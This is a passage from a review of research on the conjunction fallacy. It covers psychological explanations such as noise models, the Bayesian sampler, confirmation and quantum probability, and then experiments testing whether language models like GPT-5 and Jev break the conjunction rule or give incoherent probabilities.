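
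The identity also did less well in the second experiment, where it averaged −3.90, more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values are independent. Costello and Watts combined it with another sum, which averaged 3.82, to get an overall mean of −0.01. The identity also seems to fail for Linda. In an experiment by Morier and Borgida, which Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos cite, the average estimates were 0.83 for feminist, 0.26 for bank teller, 0.36 for both and 0.60 for either, so the sum is 0.13 instead of zero. Noise may explain ordinary judgments about weather better than judgments about Linda, a character psychologists invented to mislead people.

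Costello and Watts also found that participants with higher estimated noise broke the conjunction rule more often (a correlation of 0.57), whereas the model by Nilsson and colleagues predicts the opposite. But four of the six sums Costello and Watts used to estimate each person's noise add the conjunction estimate, so anyone who overestimates conjunctions will appear noisy. The two sums without that estimate gave similar noise levels for each person, so this overlap probably doesn't fully explain the correlation.

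#### Extra noise on conjunctions

The 50 percent limit is a problem, since 85 percent of people chose the feminist bank teller. Costello and Watts respond that experiments with better controls usually find rates between 10 and 50 percent. They also later changed the model so that people misread conjunctions and disjunctions more often than single events, as Zhu and colleagues describe. The error rate rises from d to d + Δd because there are two events to check.

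Extra noise moves the conjunction's expected estimate closer to 0.5, which raises it if the conjunction is unlikely. If the conjunction's error rate in the example is 0.25 instead of 0.20, its expected estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.29, above the 0.26 for A. The share of violations rises from 46 to about 59 percent, again ignoring ties. In this example, any Δd above about 0.014 makes the conjunction's average estimate higher than A's.

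If the noise is equal, averaging many answers removes the violation, but with extra noise on conjunctions it can persist however many answers are averaged, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. The extra noise also shifts the expected value of the additive identity from zero to 2Δd × [P(A) + P(B) − 1], which is slightly negative when both events are unlikely and slightly positive when both are likely. An experimenter can check that pattern separately from the conjunction rule.

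### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues get almost the same predictions without any misreading. They start from the fact that small samples give extreme proportions. Someone who imagines three women like Linda, none of them a bank teller, should not conclude that Linda can't possibly be one. A sensible person would combine the sample with a prior, which is an expectation about probabilities held before seeing any cases. In their model, the estimate is

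(S + β)/(N + 2β)

where N is the number of cases the person remembers or imagines, S is the number that fit, and β sets the strength of the prior. The formula works as if the person had also seen β cases that fit and β that did not. With β = 1, no bank tellers among three women gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2.

On average S is N × P, so the expected estimate is

[N/(N + 2β)] × P + β/(N + 2β)

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). With β = 1 and N = 3, d is 0.2, and the expected estimates in the running example are again 0.26 and 0.248. In the noise model, the pull towards 0.5 is a fault in memory, whereas here it is a correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average, if the prior is roughly right. Zhu and colleagues say that people give up coherence to gain accuracy.

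In this model, the counterpart to extra noise on conjunctions is a smaller number of cases. Checking two properties takes longer than checking one, so a person may get through fewer cases in the same time. Suppose someone considers three cases for "bank teller" but only two for "feminist bank teller". If none of them fit, which is likely for rare events, the estimates are (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2 and (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.25. The person rates the conjunction higher without having imagined any feminist bank tellers. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08 and fresh cases for each question, the model produces a violation about 77 percent of the time, so it can account for violation rates above half.

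Zhu and colleagues used conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, to distinguish the sampler from the noise model. In the noise model, the person reads both events with errors and then divides one count by the other. In the sampler, the person imagines only icy days and applies the usual formula. The models therefore make different predictions for certain combinations of estimates when events are closely linked. The experiment had 59 participants and used the pairs "icy, frosty" and "normal, typical". Under the noise model, four such combinations for each pair should have averaged zero. Seven of the eight differed from zero in the directions the sampler predicts. The sampler also gave the best fit to the average answers of 40 participants, compared with 18 for the noise model.

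That result supports one way of handling conditional probabilities more than it supports the prior as an alternative to noise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a noise model could also assume people imagine only icy days, and that its average predictions would then be identical to the sampler's. When they fitted the full spread of answers in a second experiment and allowed samples of 24 or more, the noise model did better. The spread should eventually help to decide between the two models, because the sampler keeps every answer away from 0 and 1, while the noise model moves only the averages inwards and still allows some extreme answers.

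The sampler is also not fully rational. Someone who considers every probability of "A and B" equally likely in advance, and also every probability of "A and not B", cannot consistently think the same about A, whose probability is the sum of the two. A fully consistent prior would be just as easy to use, but it would give coherent averages and no violations above the chance rate. The model therefore explains the fallacy only if people apply one all-purpose prior to every question. It also does not easily explain direct choices. A person who sees both statements together could easily use the same imagined cases for both, which should make violations rarer, but they are more common in choices than in separate estimates.

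### Inductive confirmation

A description can make a statement more probable without making it very probable. Philosophers say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, even if that probability stays low. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, propose that people who commit the fallacy are judging how strongly the description confirms each statement, often accurately, when they have been asked how probable each statement is.

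Invented numbers show how the two come apart. Suppose that 2 percent of all women are bank tellers, but only 1 percent of women who fit Linda's description are. Suppose also that 10 percent of bank tellers are active feminists, but 60 percent of those who fit the description are. Writing e for the description, A for "bank teller" and B for "feminist", the change in the conjunction's probability is the product of two ratios:

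P(A and B given e)/P(A and B) = [P(A given e)/P(A)] × [P(B given A and e)/P(B given A)] = 0.5 × 6 = 3

The description halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller, from 2 to 1 percent, and triples the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The conjunction is still less probable than "bank teller", but the description supports it far better. This comparison uses ratios, which are only one of several ways to measure confirmation. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) explains that Crupi and colleagues proved that, whichever measure is used, the evidence confirms the conjunction more than the single statement if three conditions hold. The classic problems satisfy all three.

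On this account, violations depend on how strongly the description supports the added part, whereas on the averaging and noise accounts they depend on how probable that part is. Support and probability usually go together, as in Linda's case, where the description supports her being a feminist and also makes it likely. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, separated the two in four studies. One problem described a person with a degree in violin performance and asked whether he was an expert mountaineer. The added part was either that he gives music lessons or that he owns an umbrella. He very likely owns an umbrella, but a violin degree is no evidence of that. The umbrella should produce more violations if probability matters, and the music lessons should if support does. Most violations involved the music lessons.

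The umbrella result is hard to explain by plain averaging or by the simple noise model. If nearly every mountaineer owns an umbrella, "mountaineer who owns an umbrella" is almost as probable as "mountaineer", and random error should reverse their order most often when the probabilities are this close.

Other evidence is less favourable. In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), 80 people estimated probabilities in five problems and then rated how strongly each piece of information supported each statement. In the three problems with a description, between 36 and 44 percent broke the rule. Participants who thought the description gave more support to the added part gave that part a higher probability, but they did not give the conjunction a significantly higher probability or break the rule significantly more often. A statistical model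 that used only the support ratings identified 19 percent of the violations.

Fisk and colleagues chose added parts that all had strong support, with no equivalent of the umbrella, so their study mainly compares people who saw more support with people who saw a little less. The two findings are compatible if support determines which problems produce the fallacy but not which people commit it. Even then, nobody has specified how people turn a judgment of support into a number for the conjunction, so the account can predict which problems will produce more violations but not how far the conjunction's rating will exceed the part's.

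### Quantum probability models

Some psychologists explain the fallacy with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. In ordinary probability theory, a person assigns a probability to every combination of answers, including "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller but not feminist". Quantum models allow pairs of questions for which a person has no probabilities for the combined answers. Quantum theorists call such questions incompatible, and a person has to consider them one after the other.

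The model represents beliefs as an arrow of length 1 and each answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection on that direction, which in two dimensions is cos² of the angle between them. Suppose "feminist" lies 30 degrees from the arrow and "bank teller" lies 80 degrees from it on the same side. The probability of "bank teller" alone is cos² 80°, or about 0.03. But a person may first say yes to "feminist", with probability cos² 30° = 0.75, which moves the arrow to that direction. "Bank teller" is then only 50 degrees away and has a probability of about 0.41, so thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. The probability of saying yes to both in this order is 0.75 × 0.41, or about 0.31, which is higher than the 0.03 for "bank teller" alone.

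In *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015) apply a four-dimensional quantum model to the Linda problem. They assume that people consider the likelier part, "feminist", first. The model then gives 0.84 × 0.35 = 0.29 for the conjunction, but only 0.07 for "bank teller" alone. In the opposite order, the conjunction would be 0.07 × 0.28 = 0.02, which is below 0.07, as the conjunction rule requires.

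The order of the questions should therefore matter. Someone who has just judged "bank teller" will tend to start from that answer when judging the conjunction, so they should make fewer errors than someone who judges the conjunction first. Busemeyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and others that found the fallacy only when the conjunction came first. Similarly, in data from Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen, the average estimate for the conjunction exceeded the estimate for its less likely part by more than 10 percentage points in 7 of 24 conditions with the conjunction first, and in 5 of 36 with it last.

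The models also predict that the share of people who say yes to one of two questions and no to the other will be exactly the same whichever question comes first, even if the order changes how many say yes to each. Busemeyer and colleagues report support for this from 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents. Those surveys were about question order in general, not conjunctions.

Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, object that existing findings either contradict the quantum probability approach or give it limited support. In one of their examples, the added detail is that Linda owns black shoes, which is almost certainly true but should not make her seem more likely to be a bank teller. Busemeyer and colleagues reply that their four-dimensional model fits this case if people can think about shoes and jobs together but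 not about feminism and jobs together. They made that assumption after the results were known, and they describe the numbers they chose as "somewhat arbitrary". The model can predict where the fallacy will occur only after an experimenter has found out which questions are incompatible, meaning that people cannot think about them together.

Under the model, a conjunction also cannot be rated above both of its parts. Average ratings fit this prediction, but nearly half of the Stanford students who judged the runner rated the conjunction above both parts, so the model must also include some random error to explain their ratings.

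Even a clear order effect would not require quantum mathematics. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) proved that essentially any set of answers to questions in sequence has a classical model, as long as answering one question can change a person's state of mind before the next. Order effects rule out only the classical models in which answering a question leaves beliefs unchanged. They are evidence that people form some of their answers on the spot, whether the process is modeled with quantum or classical mathematics.

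### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these explanations can each be partly true. Any judgment contains some random error, and a person who compares Linda with a stereotype may also have an unreliable memory. The weather experiments are good evidence that noise, or a correction for small samples, produces many violations without any heuristic. The 85 percent rate for Linda and the umbrella result suggest that it also matters how well the description fits the added part.

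Two experiments distinguish the accounts most clearly. In one, the conjunction includes a part that is very likely but unrelated to the description, such as owning an umbrella. In the other, people answer the same questions many times, and researchers average each person's answers.

| Account | Likely but unrelated added part | After averaging many answers | Most distinctive trace |
|---|---|---|---|
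| Representativeness | Few violations | They remain | Violations follow other people's resemblance ratings |
| Averaging the parts | Many violations | They remain or increase | The conjunction estimate lies between those of its parts |
| Noise, equal for all statements | Close to half of answers | They disappear, unless the two probabilities are equal | The additive identity averages zero, and sums with one leftover d all have the same value |
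| Noise, greater for conjunctions | Can exceed half of answers | They can remain for unlikely events | The additive identity shifts with P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Bayesian sampler | As for noise, depending on the number of cases imagined | They remain only if people imagine fewer cases for conjunctions | Very few answers close to 0 or 1 |
| Inductive confirmation | Few violations | They remain | Violations follow how much the description raises the added part's probability |
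| Quantum probability | Few violations, if people can consider both parts together | They remain | More violations when people judge the conjunction before its part |

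## Do language models commit the conjunction fallacy in their answers?

Psychologists developed these explanations for people, but several could also apply to a language model. A model learns from human writing, including the stereotypes in it, and might rate a statement by how well it fits a description. The error is easiest to look for in the model's answers.

An experimenter can ask a model which of two statements is more probable and count the wrong choices, or ask for the probability of each statement and compare the numbers. The two methods can give different results. A model that has learned the textbook solution may choose correctly but still give probabilities that break the conjunction rule when asked about each statement separately. A model may also choose wrongly, even though its probabilities obey the rule, because it takes the question to be about which statement suits Linda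 better. Only the second method measures the excess of the conjunction's probability over that of its conjunct, so only it directly tests whether the model's credences are coherent.

### Early models

The first results came from asking models to choose between answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites Binz and Schulz's 2023 finding that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, committed the fallacy on the Linda problem.

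Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, at first found the same with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Suri described the result in a widely read post on social media, and the next day ChatGPT gave the correct answer. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback had corrected the answer. Whatever the reason, they could no longer use the Linda problem to test how the model judged conjunctions.

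Researchers wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colorful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café. They asked whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the conjunction, "an artist who likes to read", in 18 of 20 fresh chats, as did 10 of 20 people.

This is only a rough comparison. Someone who reads in a café very probably likes to read, so the two options are almost equally likely, and people flipping coins would get about 10 out of 20. The 20 chats also show how consistently one model answers one prompt, rather than how 20 different judges answer it. The prompt told ChatGPT to answer without justification, which kept it from working through the problem first. Still, choosing the wrong option in 18 out of 20 chats is a strong preference.

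### Reasoning or recall?

Later models usually solve the original Linda problem. But the problem and its solution appear in many textbooks and websites, so a model can answer correctly from memory. To find out whether a model is applying the conjunction rule, researchers have to change the problem and see whether the model still answers correctly.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on pairs of conjunction problems that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. They counted the pairs in which a model solved only the original and the pairs in which it solved only the altered version. If the detail doesn't affect whether the model solves a problem, the two counts should be about equal.

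In one test of 500 problems, each prompt included a solved example before the real question. When the researchers changed the example's subject from Linda to Bob, every model did worse, although the real questions stayed the same. The name "Linda" seems to help models identify the type of problem. Naming the fallacy in the prompt, or explaining how to avoid it, also improved their answers.

Another test of 400 problems replaced the added event with one unrelated to the description. One problem described Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who cares about preserving his cultural heritage. The options were that Kai works in law enforcement, or that he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation organizations. The altered version changed the second option to say that he works in law enforcement and learns to play the ukulele. Almost all the models made fewer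 errors when the added event was unrelated.

People are similarly affected by how well a detail fits the person, and the result is what representativeness and inductive confirmation would predict. But averaging could also explain it, because a random hobby is usually less probable than one that suits the person and so would lower the average. A better test would add an unrelated detail that is almost certainly true, like the mountaineer's umbrella.

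A third test used 100 problems about celebrities. In one, Taylor Swift is about to go on tour, and the options are that the first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but the tour eventually sells over a million tickets. Models did better when the singer was an unknown named "Lauren". Jiang and colleagues treat the name as irrelevant. It doesn't affect the conjunction rule, but it does change the probabilities, because Taylor Swift is very likely to sell a million tickets and Lauren is not. A likely added event produces more errors under both averaging and noise, so the models may have been responding to the probabilities and not just to a famous name.

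Removing the meaning of the trigger words can also reduce the error. Jhang cites an experiment by Chadimová and colleagues, who replaced these words in a modified Linda problem with hashes, which are meaningless strings of characters. The models then broke the conjunction rule less often.

#### The right answer to a different question

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed famous puzzles to make them trivial. Their version of the Linda problem keeps the description and adds that she is active in the feminist movement. It then asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement, which the added detail already answers.

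OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose "bank teller" and justified its choice by explaining the original problem and stating the conjunction rule. But neither option was a conjunction, so the rule didn't apply. This mistake is almost the opposite of the conjunction fallacy. If a model can recite the rule without noticing that it doesn't apply, a correct answer to the original problem is weak evidence of how the model judges probabilities.

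The same thing happened with other puzzles. On 97 famous puzzles, o1 solved 87 percent of the originals and 60 percent of the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94 and 63 percent, and o3 solved 88 and 74 percent. These gaps exaggerate how often models would fail on trivial versions that weren't selected to cause failures, because the instructions for writing them were to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try again if they did not.

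To check whether memory of the famous puzzles caused the errors, Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the trivial puzzles new settings but kept their logic. Every model did better on these than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzles, so the resemblance must have lowered their scores. o1's score rose from 50 to 59 percent. It still missed 41 percent of these very easy problems, and memory of a famous puzzle is a less convincing explanation for those errors.

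### Jev and the edited problem

These models are now old, but a more recent one shows an even sharper difference between a famous problem and an edited version. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev. Software gives Jev a description of a situation and a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Almeida (2026) explains in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that TypeSafe trains the model to make calibrated decisions, and that it produces all its outputs at once instead of one token after another. Jev therefore can't write out its reasoning before it answers. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.

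Jev's probabilities are well calibrated on many tasks. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets and found that its calibration matched that of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that, unlike Jev, writes text.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a conjunction problem in its original form and again with edited wording. Both versions ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The paper does not print the edited wording, so readers cannot tell which change caused the different results.

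Jev answered each version 500 times, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. It was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version.

| Version | Correct choices | Probability for the correct option, listed first | Probability for the correct option, listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 of 500 | 93.6% | 86.5% |
| Edited | 0 of 500 | 2.9% | 2.2% |

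Memorization would explain this result, but Imperatrice and colleagues point out that the result does not prove that Jev memorized the original. Jev also handled new wording in other kinds of problem, making no errors on three adapted versions of well-known trick questions, again with 500 trials each. Its trouble with the edited problem may therefore have more to do with conjunctions than with unfamiliar text.

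Five hundred identical answers to one problem are also closer to one observation than to 500, so the researchers wrote 30 more conjunction problems, which varied in subject, wording, grammar, language and the plausibility of the added event. Jev was wrong in 54 percent of 15,000 trials. It was wrong every time on nine problems and right every time on eleven. It chose correctly in 40 percent of trials when the conjunction was listed first and in 52 percent when it was listed second. On two problems, reversing the order changed its score from 0 to 100 percent. Jev does not always prefer the conjunction, but it does not seem to apply the conjunction rule consistently either.

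When Jev chooses between two statements in these experiments, it gives each a probability of being the right choice, and the two probabilities add up to 1. A value of 0.97 for the longer statement means that Jev confidently chose the wrong option, not that it gives a 97 percent chance to both parts being true. Nobody asked Jev how probable each statement was on its own, so these trials cannot provide an excess.

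Good calibration doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because it describes a large group of answers as a whole. Jev could be right on 97 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.97 and still be wrong on nearly every conjunction problem among them, if such problems are rare.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked for numbers instead of choices and used questions with no textbook answer. The questions came from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who surveyed 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. They judged single results first, such as Biden winning Ohio, and then conjunctions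 (Biden wins Ohio and Missouri), disjunctions (Biden wins Ohio or Missouri) and conditional probabilities.

Imannezhad and colleagues ran one GPT-5 session for each of 553 of these people, prompting the model to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. They repeated the original instructions to give first impressions and added an instruction to answer as if nobody knew the election result. GPT-5 then answered the 78 questions one at a time, with access only to the opening instructions and its seven most recent questions and answers. The researchers chose this limit as a rough equivalent of human working memory.

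| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Conjunctions rated above both parts | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error in P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum of the four joint results | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

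GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule about a third as often as people did. The simple noise model allows the 58.5 percent rate for people, because a conjunction counts as a violation here if it exceeds either part. The model's limit of half of answers applies only when the conjunction is compared with a single part. If all three estimates varied randomly around the same value, the conjunction would exceed at least one part in two-thirds of cases.

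The "four joint results" in the table are the possible outcomes for two states: Trump wins both, Biden wins both, or they split the states in one of two ways. Their probabilities should add up to 100 percent. People missed that total by an average of 125 percentage points, so many of them must have given estimates that added up to more than 200 percent. A pull towards 50 percent cannot fully explain errors this large, because four estimates of 50 percent add up to only 200 percent. GPT-5's four estimates almost always added up to 100 percent.

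#### Was the comparison fair?

GPT-5 was trained on text written after the election, so its answers could have drawn on the results in each state. It does not seem to have simply reported them, since it made Trump the favourite in Georgia by 10 percentage points on average, although Biden won there. The researchers also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, and the share of conjunctions that broke the rule fell to 12.9 percent. Knowledge of the results therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5 made so few errors in the original task.

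The model's error rates did not depend clearly on the age, gender or education of the invented people in the prompts, but they did differ between the two sets of states. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that making GPT-5 imitate people should, if anything, have increased its errors, so the low rate is a cautious estimate.

The comparison probably favoured GPT-5 in one respect. The researchers left its reasoning effort at the default setting, medium, so the model could work through each question before answering. The instructions asked for first impressions, and people who follow that instruction do not stop to calculate.

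#### Two coherent sets of numbers

Oddly, GPT-5's probabilities added up very well but still broke the conjunction rule in almost a fifth of cases. The model may have given two sets of numbers that were each coherent but inconsistent with each other.

Suppose that GPT-5 first gives Biden a 6 percent chance of winning Missouri and Trump a 94 percent chance. Later it gives an 8 percent chance to Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, 24 percent to Biden winning only Ohio, 1 percent to Biden winning only Missouri, and 67 percent to Trump winning both. Each set of answers adds up to 100 percent and is consistent by itself. But the later answers imply that Biden has a 9 percent chance in Missouri (8 plus 1), not 6. Together, the two sets violate the conjunction rule, because they give Biden a higher chance of winning both states (8 percent) than of winning Missouri (6 percent).

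Four estimates that are never negative and add up to 100 percent are always coherent. So when both of GPT-5's totals are right, any violation must come from a mismatch between its single and joint answers. The limit on what GPT-5 could see may have caused the mismatch. The single questions came first, so GPT-5 soon could no longer see its answers to them. Questions about the same two states were grouped together, so it could often see some of its other joint answers. Imannezhad and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so this explanation is still a guess.

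### Do the errors look human?

Imannezhad and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors fit an early quantum model of judgment by Busemeyer and others. In that model, the probability of a conjunction can exceed that of its less likely part but never that of both parts, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and conjunction errors go together with disjunction errors. GPT-5's answers had all three features, but people's answers did not, so Huang and colleagues later added noise to the quantum model. Imannezhad and colleagues caution that the correlation of 0.97 could be a side effect of GPT-5 making so few errors.

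There is also a simpler explanation for that correlation. Rearranging the additive identity gives

P(A and B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A or B)

The left side is the amount by which the conjunction exceeds A, and the right side is the amount by which the disjunction falls short of B. Any set of numbers that satisfies the identity, however it was produced, therefore has conjunction and disjunction errors of equal size. If GPT-5's answers roughly satisfied the identity, we would expect nearly equal error rates, such as 18.8 and 18.7 percent, and a correlation close to 1.

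We also don't need a quantum model to explain the lack of conjunctions rated above both parts. GPT-5 put Trump 82 points ahead of Biden in Missouri, and Biden 39 points ahead of Trump in Michigan. With such large differences, one part of a conjunction is often much more probable than the other, so a small inconsistency can lift the conjunction above the less likely part but not above both.

If noise made GPT-5 misread cases about a quarter of the time, as it seemed to with people in the Irish weather experiments, its estimates for the four joint results would add up to about 150 percent. The actual sums differed from 100 percent by only a tenth of a percentage point on average. GPT-5's estimates can therefore contain very little of the misreading that Costello and Watts propose, or of the pull towards 50 percent in the Bayesian sampler.

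Older models were less coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent probability judgments in large language models*, tested models with probability identities, such as the additive identity, which any coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. Jhang reports that the models' answers violated these identities, but by smaller amounts in larger models. GPT-5's near-perfect totals continue that trend, and they also show that a model can lose the most typical signs of human noise and still break the conjunction rule.

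### New descriptions, together and apart

The election questions avoid memorized answers, but they offer no description like Linda's for a model to match. Jhang wrote 20 new descriptions of people, each with one statement that fits and another that is unlikely. One describes Tomasz, a 34-year-old who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and records every bird species he sees. The fitting statement is that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and the unlikely one is that he drives a long-haul truck for a living.

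Jhang asked language models for the probability of each of two statements, of both together, and of at least one. In one condition, the model answered each question in a separate conversation, so it couldn't compare its answers. In the other, it gave all four numbers in one reply. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and high reasoning settings. In a separate conversation, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 percent chance that Tomasz was both a truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club.

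Jhang measured the excess over the unlikely statement, which in this example is P(both) − P(truck driver). This equals the excess defined earlier, unless a model rates the "unlikely" statement as the more likely of the two. Before collecting the main data, Jhang planned to test whether the average excess would be above zero when the questions were asked separately. The average was below zero for Sonnet 5.5 and for Flash with the high setting, so on average these two models rated the conjunction as less probable than the unlikely statement, as the rule requires, even though they could not see their other answers.

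Asking the questions together still made a difference. It lowered the average excess in all four cases.

| Model | Average excess when asked separately, minus average excess when asked together |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.46 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.30 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 3.37 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 3.34 points |

Jhang decided in advance that differences under 5 points would be too small to matter much. That threshold may be too high for statements this improbable. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate for the birdwatching truck driver was only 2 percent, so a change of 2 or 3 points can be as large as the probability itself.

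Random variation between conversations probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because most of it should cancel out in an average of positive and negative differences. But asking the questions together lets the model both see that one statement includes another and adjust each number to those it has already written. Jhang's experiment cannot separate these two effects. Seeing both questions also helped people with the seven-letter words, though not in the Linda ranking task.

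Jhang's averages also measure something different from the 18.8 percent for GPT-5, which is the share of conjunctions that broke the rule. A model could rate the conjunction 4 points below the highest rating the rule allows in half of its answers and 2 points above it in the other half. Its average excess would be −1 point, even though it committed the fallacy half the time.

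## Does a model's coherence depend on how its probabilities are read?

The experiments on GPT-5 and on Jhang's new descriptions both used probabilities that the models wrote down. Researchers can also use token probabilities or count sampled answers, and the same model can appear coherent by one of these three methods and incoherent by another. A probe would add a fourth method, so it helps to know how far the other three differ.

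### Two-step questions

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared all three on questions that take two steps to answer, such as where the director of *Jaws* was born. The model must work out that Steven Spielberg directed the film, then recall that he was born in Cincinnati. Getting both steps right is a conjunction, and getting the second right is one of its parts. So if a model is 70 percent sure of its answer to the whole question, it should be at least 70 percent sure where Spielberg was born once it is told that he directed the film.

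The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, which answered each question 16 times. The three readouts were the model's stated probability that each answer was correct, its token probability for the same claim, and the share of the 16 answers that agreed. The highest score among the 16 answers counted as the model's confidence on that question.

Matta and colleagues report that the model was more confident about the whole question than about its second step in 31.0 percent of cases with sampled answers, but in only 4.9 percent with the other two readouts. The readouts rank very differently on their other measures.

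| Measure | Stated probability | Token probability | Share of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in confidence (whole) = confidence (step 1) × confidence (step 2) | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Average distance from 1 of the total confidence in rival answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

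The last three rows come from single-step factual questions. A value of 0.5 in the bottom row is no better than guessing. The readout with the most violations of the entailment check was also the best calibrated, and by far the best at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How scores near 1 hide violations

Stated and token probabilities did well on the entailment check because most of them were close to 1. Suppose a model's confidence is really 0.60 for a whole question and 0.45 for its second step, an excess of 0.15. If a readout squeezes every confidence into the range from 0.98 to 1, these become 0.992 and 0.989. The excess shrinks to 0.003, and it disappears if the model rounds to two decimal places, since both numbers become 0.99. The product rule also looks nearly satisfied, because 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98.

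The problem appears when rival answers are compared. If the model assigns 0.99 to each of six incompatible answers to a question, its total confidence is 5.94, although at most one answer can be right. The totals in the table were about this far from 1. Shares of sampled answers always add up to 1 because each answer counts towards only one group, so their perfect score on this measure isn't evidence of coherence either.

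Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can also pass a test of coherence by never committing to an answer. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to every statement and its negation, each pair adds up to 1.

### How much of the 31 percent is incoherence?

The 4.9 percent figure is too low because of crowding, but the 31 percent figure may be too high because it relies on samples of only 16 answers. Suppose a model would give its main answer 70 percent of the time for the whole question and 80 percent of the time for the second step. The model obeys the conjunction rule, but with two independent samples of 16, the whole question would still score higher about 19 percent of the time. If both true shares were 80 percent, this would happen 41 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues don't report how many violations they would expect from sampling alone.

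They argue that the violations of the entailment check are not sampling noise, because increasing the number of answers from 4 to 16 raised the average difference in confidence between two wordings of the same question from 0.438 to 0.508 across six models. But that result concerns rewording, and more samples could still reduce the entailment violations.

The check also assumes that the model can reach its final answer only by getting both steps right. Suppose it considers Spielberg and George Lucas equally likely to have directed *Jaws*, is 60 percent sure that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati, and is wrongly certain that Lucas was too. It should give Cincinnati a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80 for the whole question. Once told that Spielberg was the director, it should lower this to 0.60. These credences are coherent, but the check counts them as a violation. The same can happen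 when the model's most common answers to the two questions differ.

In smaller tests of five other models, the violation rate ranged from 14 to 40 percent. The reported standard errors imply that each rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions, so the differences between models are unreliable.

### What prompting and training changed

Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think step by step reduced its error on the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144 and its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. Its sensitivity to rewording barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. Reasoning may help a model account for a two-step question being harder than either step without making its confidence stable across rewordings.

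Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had received more training on human feedback. With the extra training, calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the product-rule error grew by 15 percent, and the scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Both comparisons used the share of sampled answers as the model's probability and included at most 200 questions per task.

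Training directly for coherence seems to work better. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with a penalty whenever its confidences allowed a Dutch book. This improved coherence more than training the model to predict which answers were correct, including on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

### A statement and its negation

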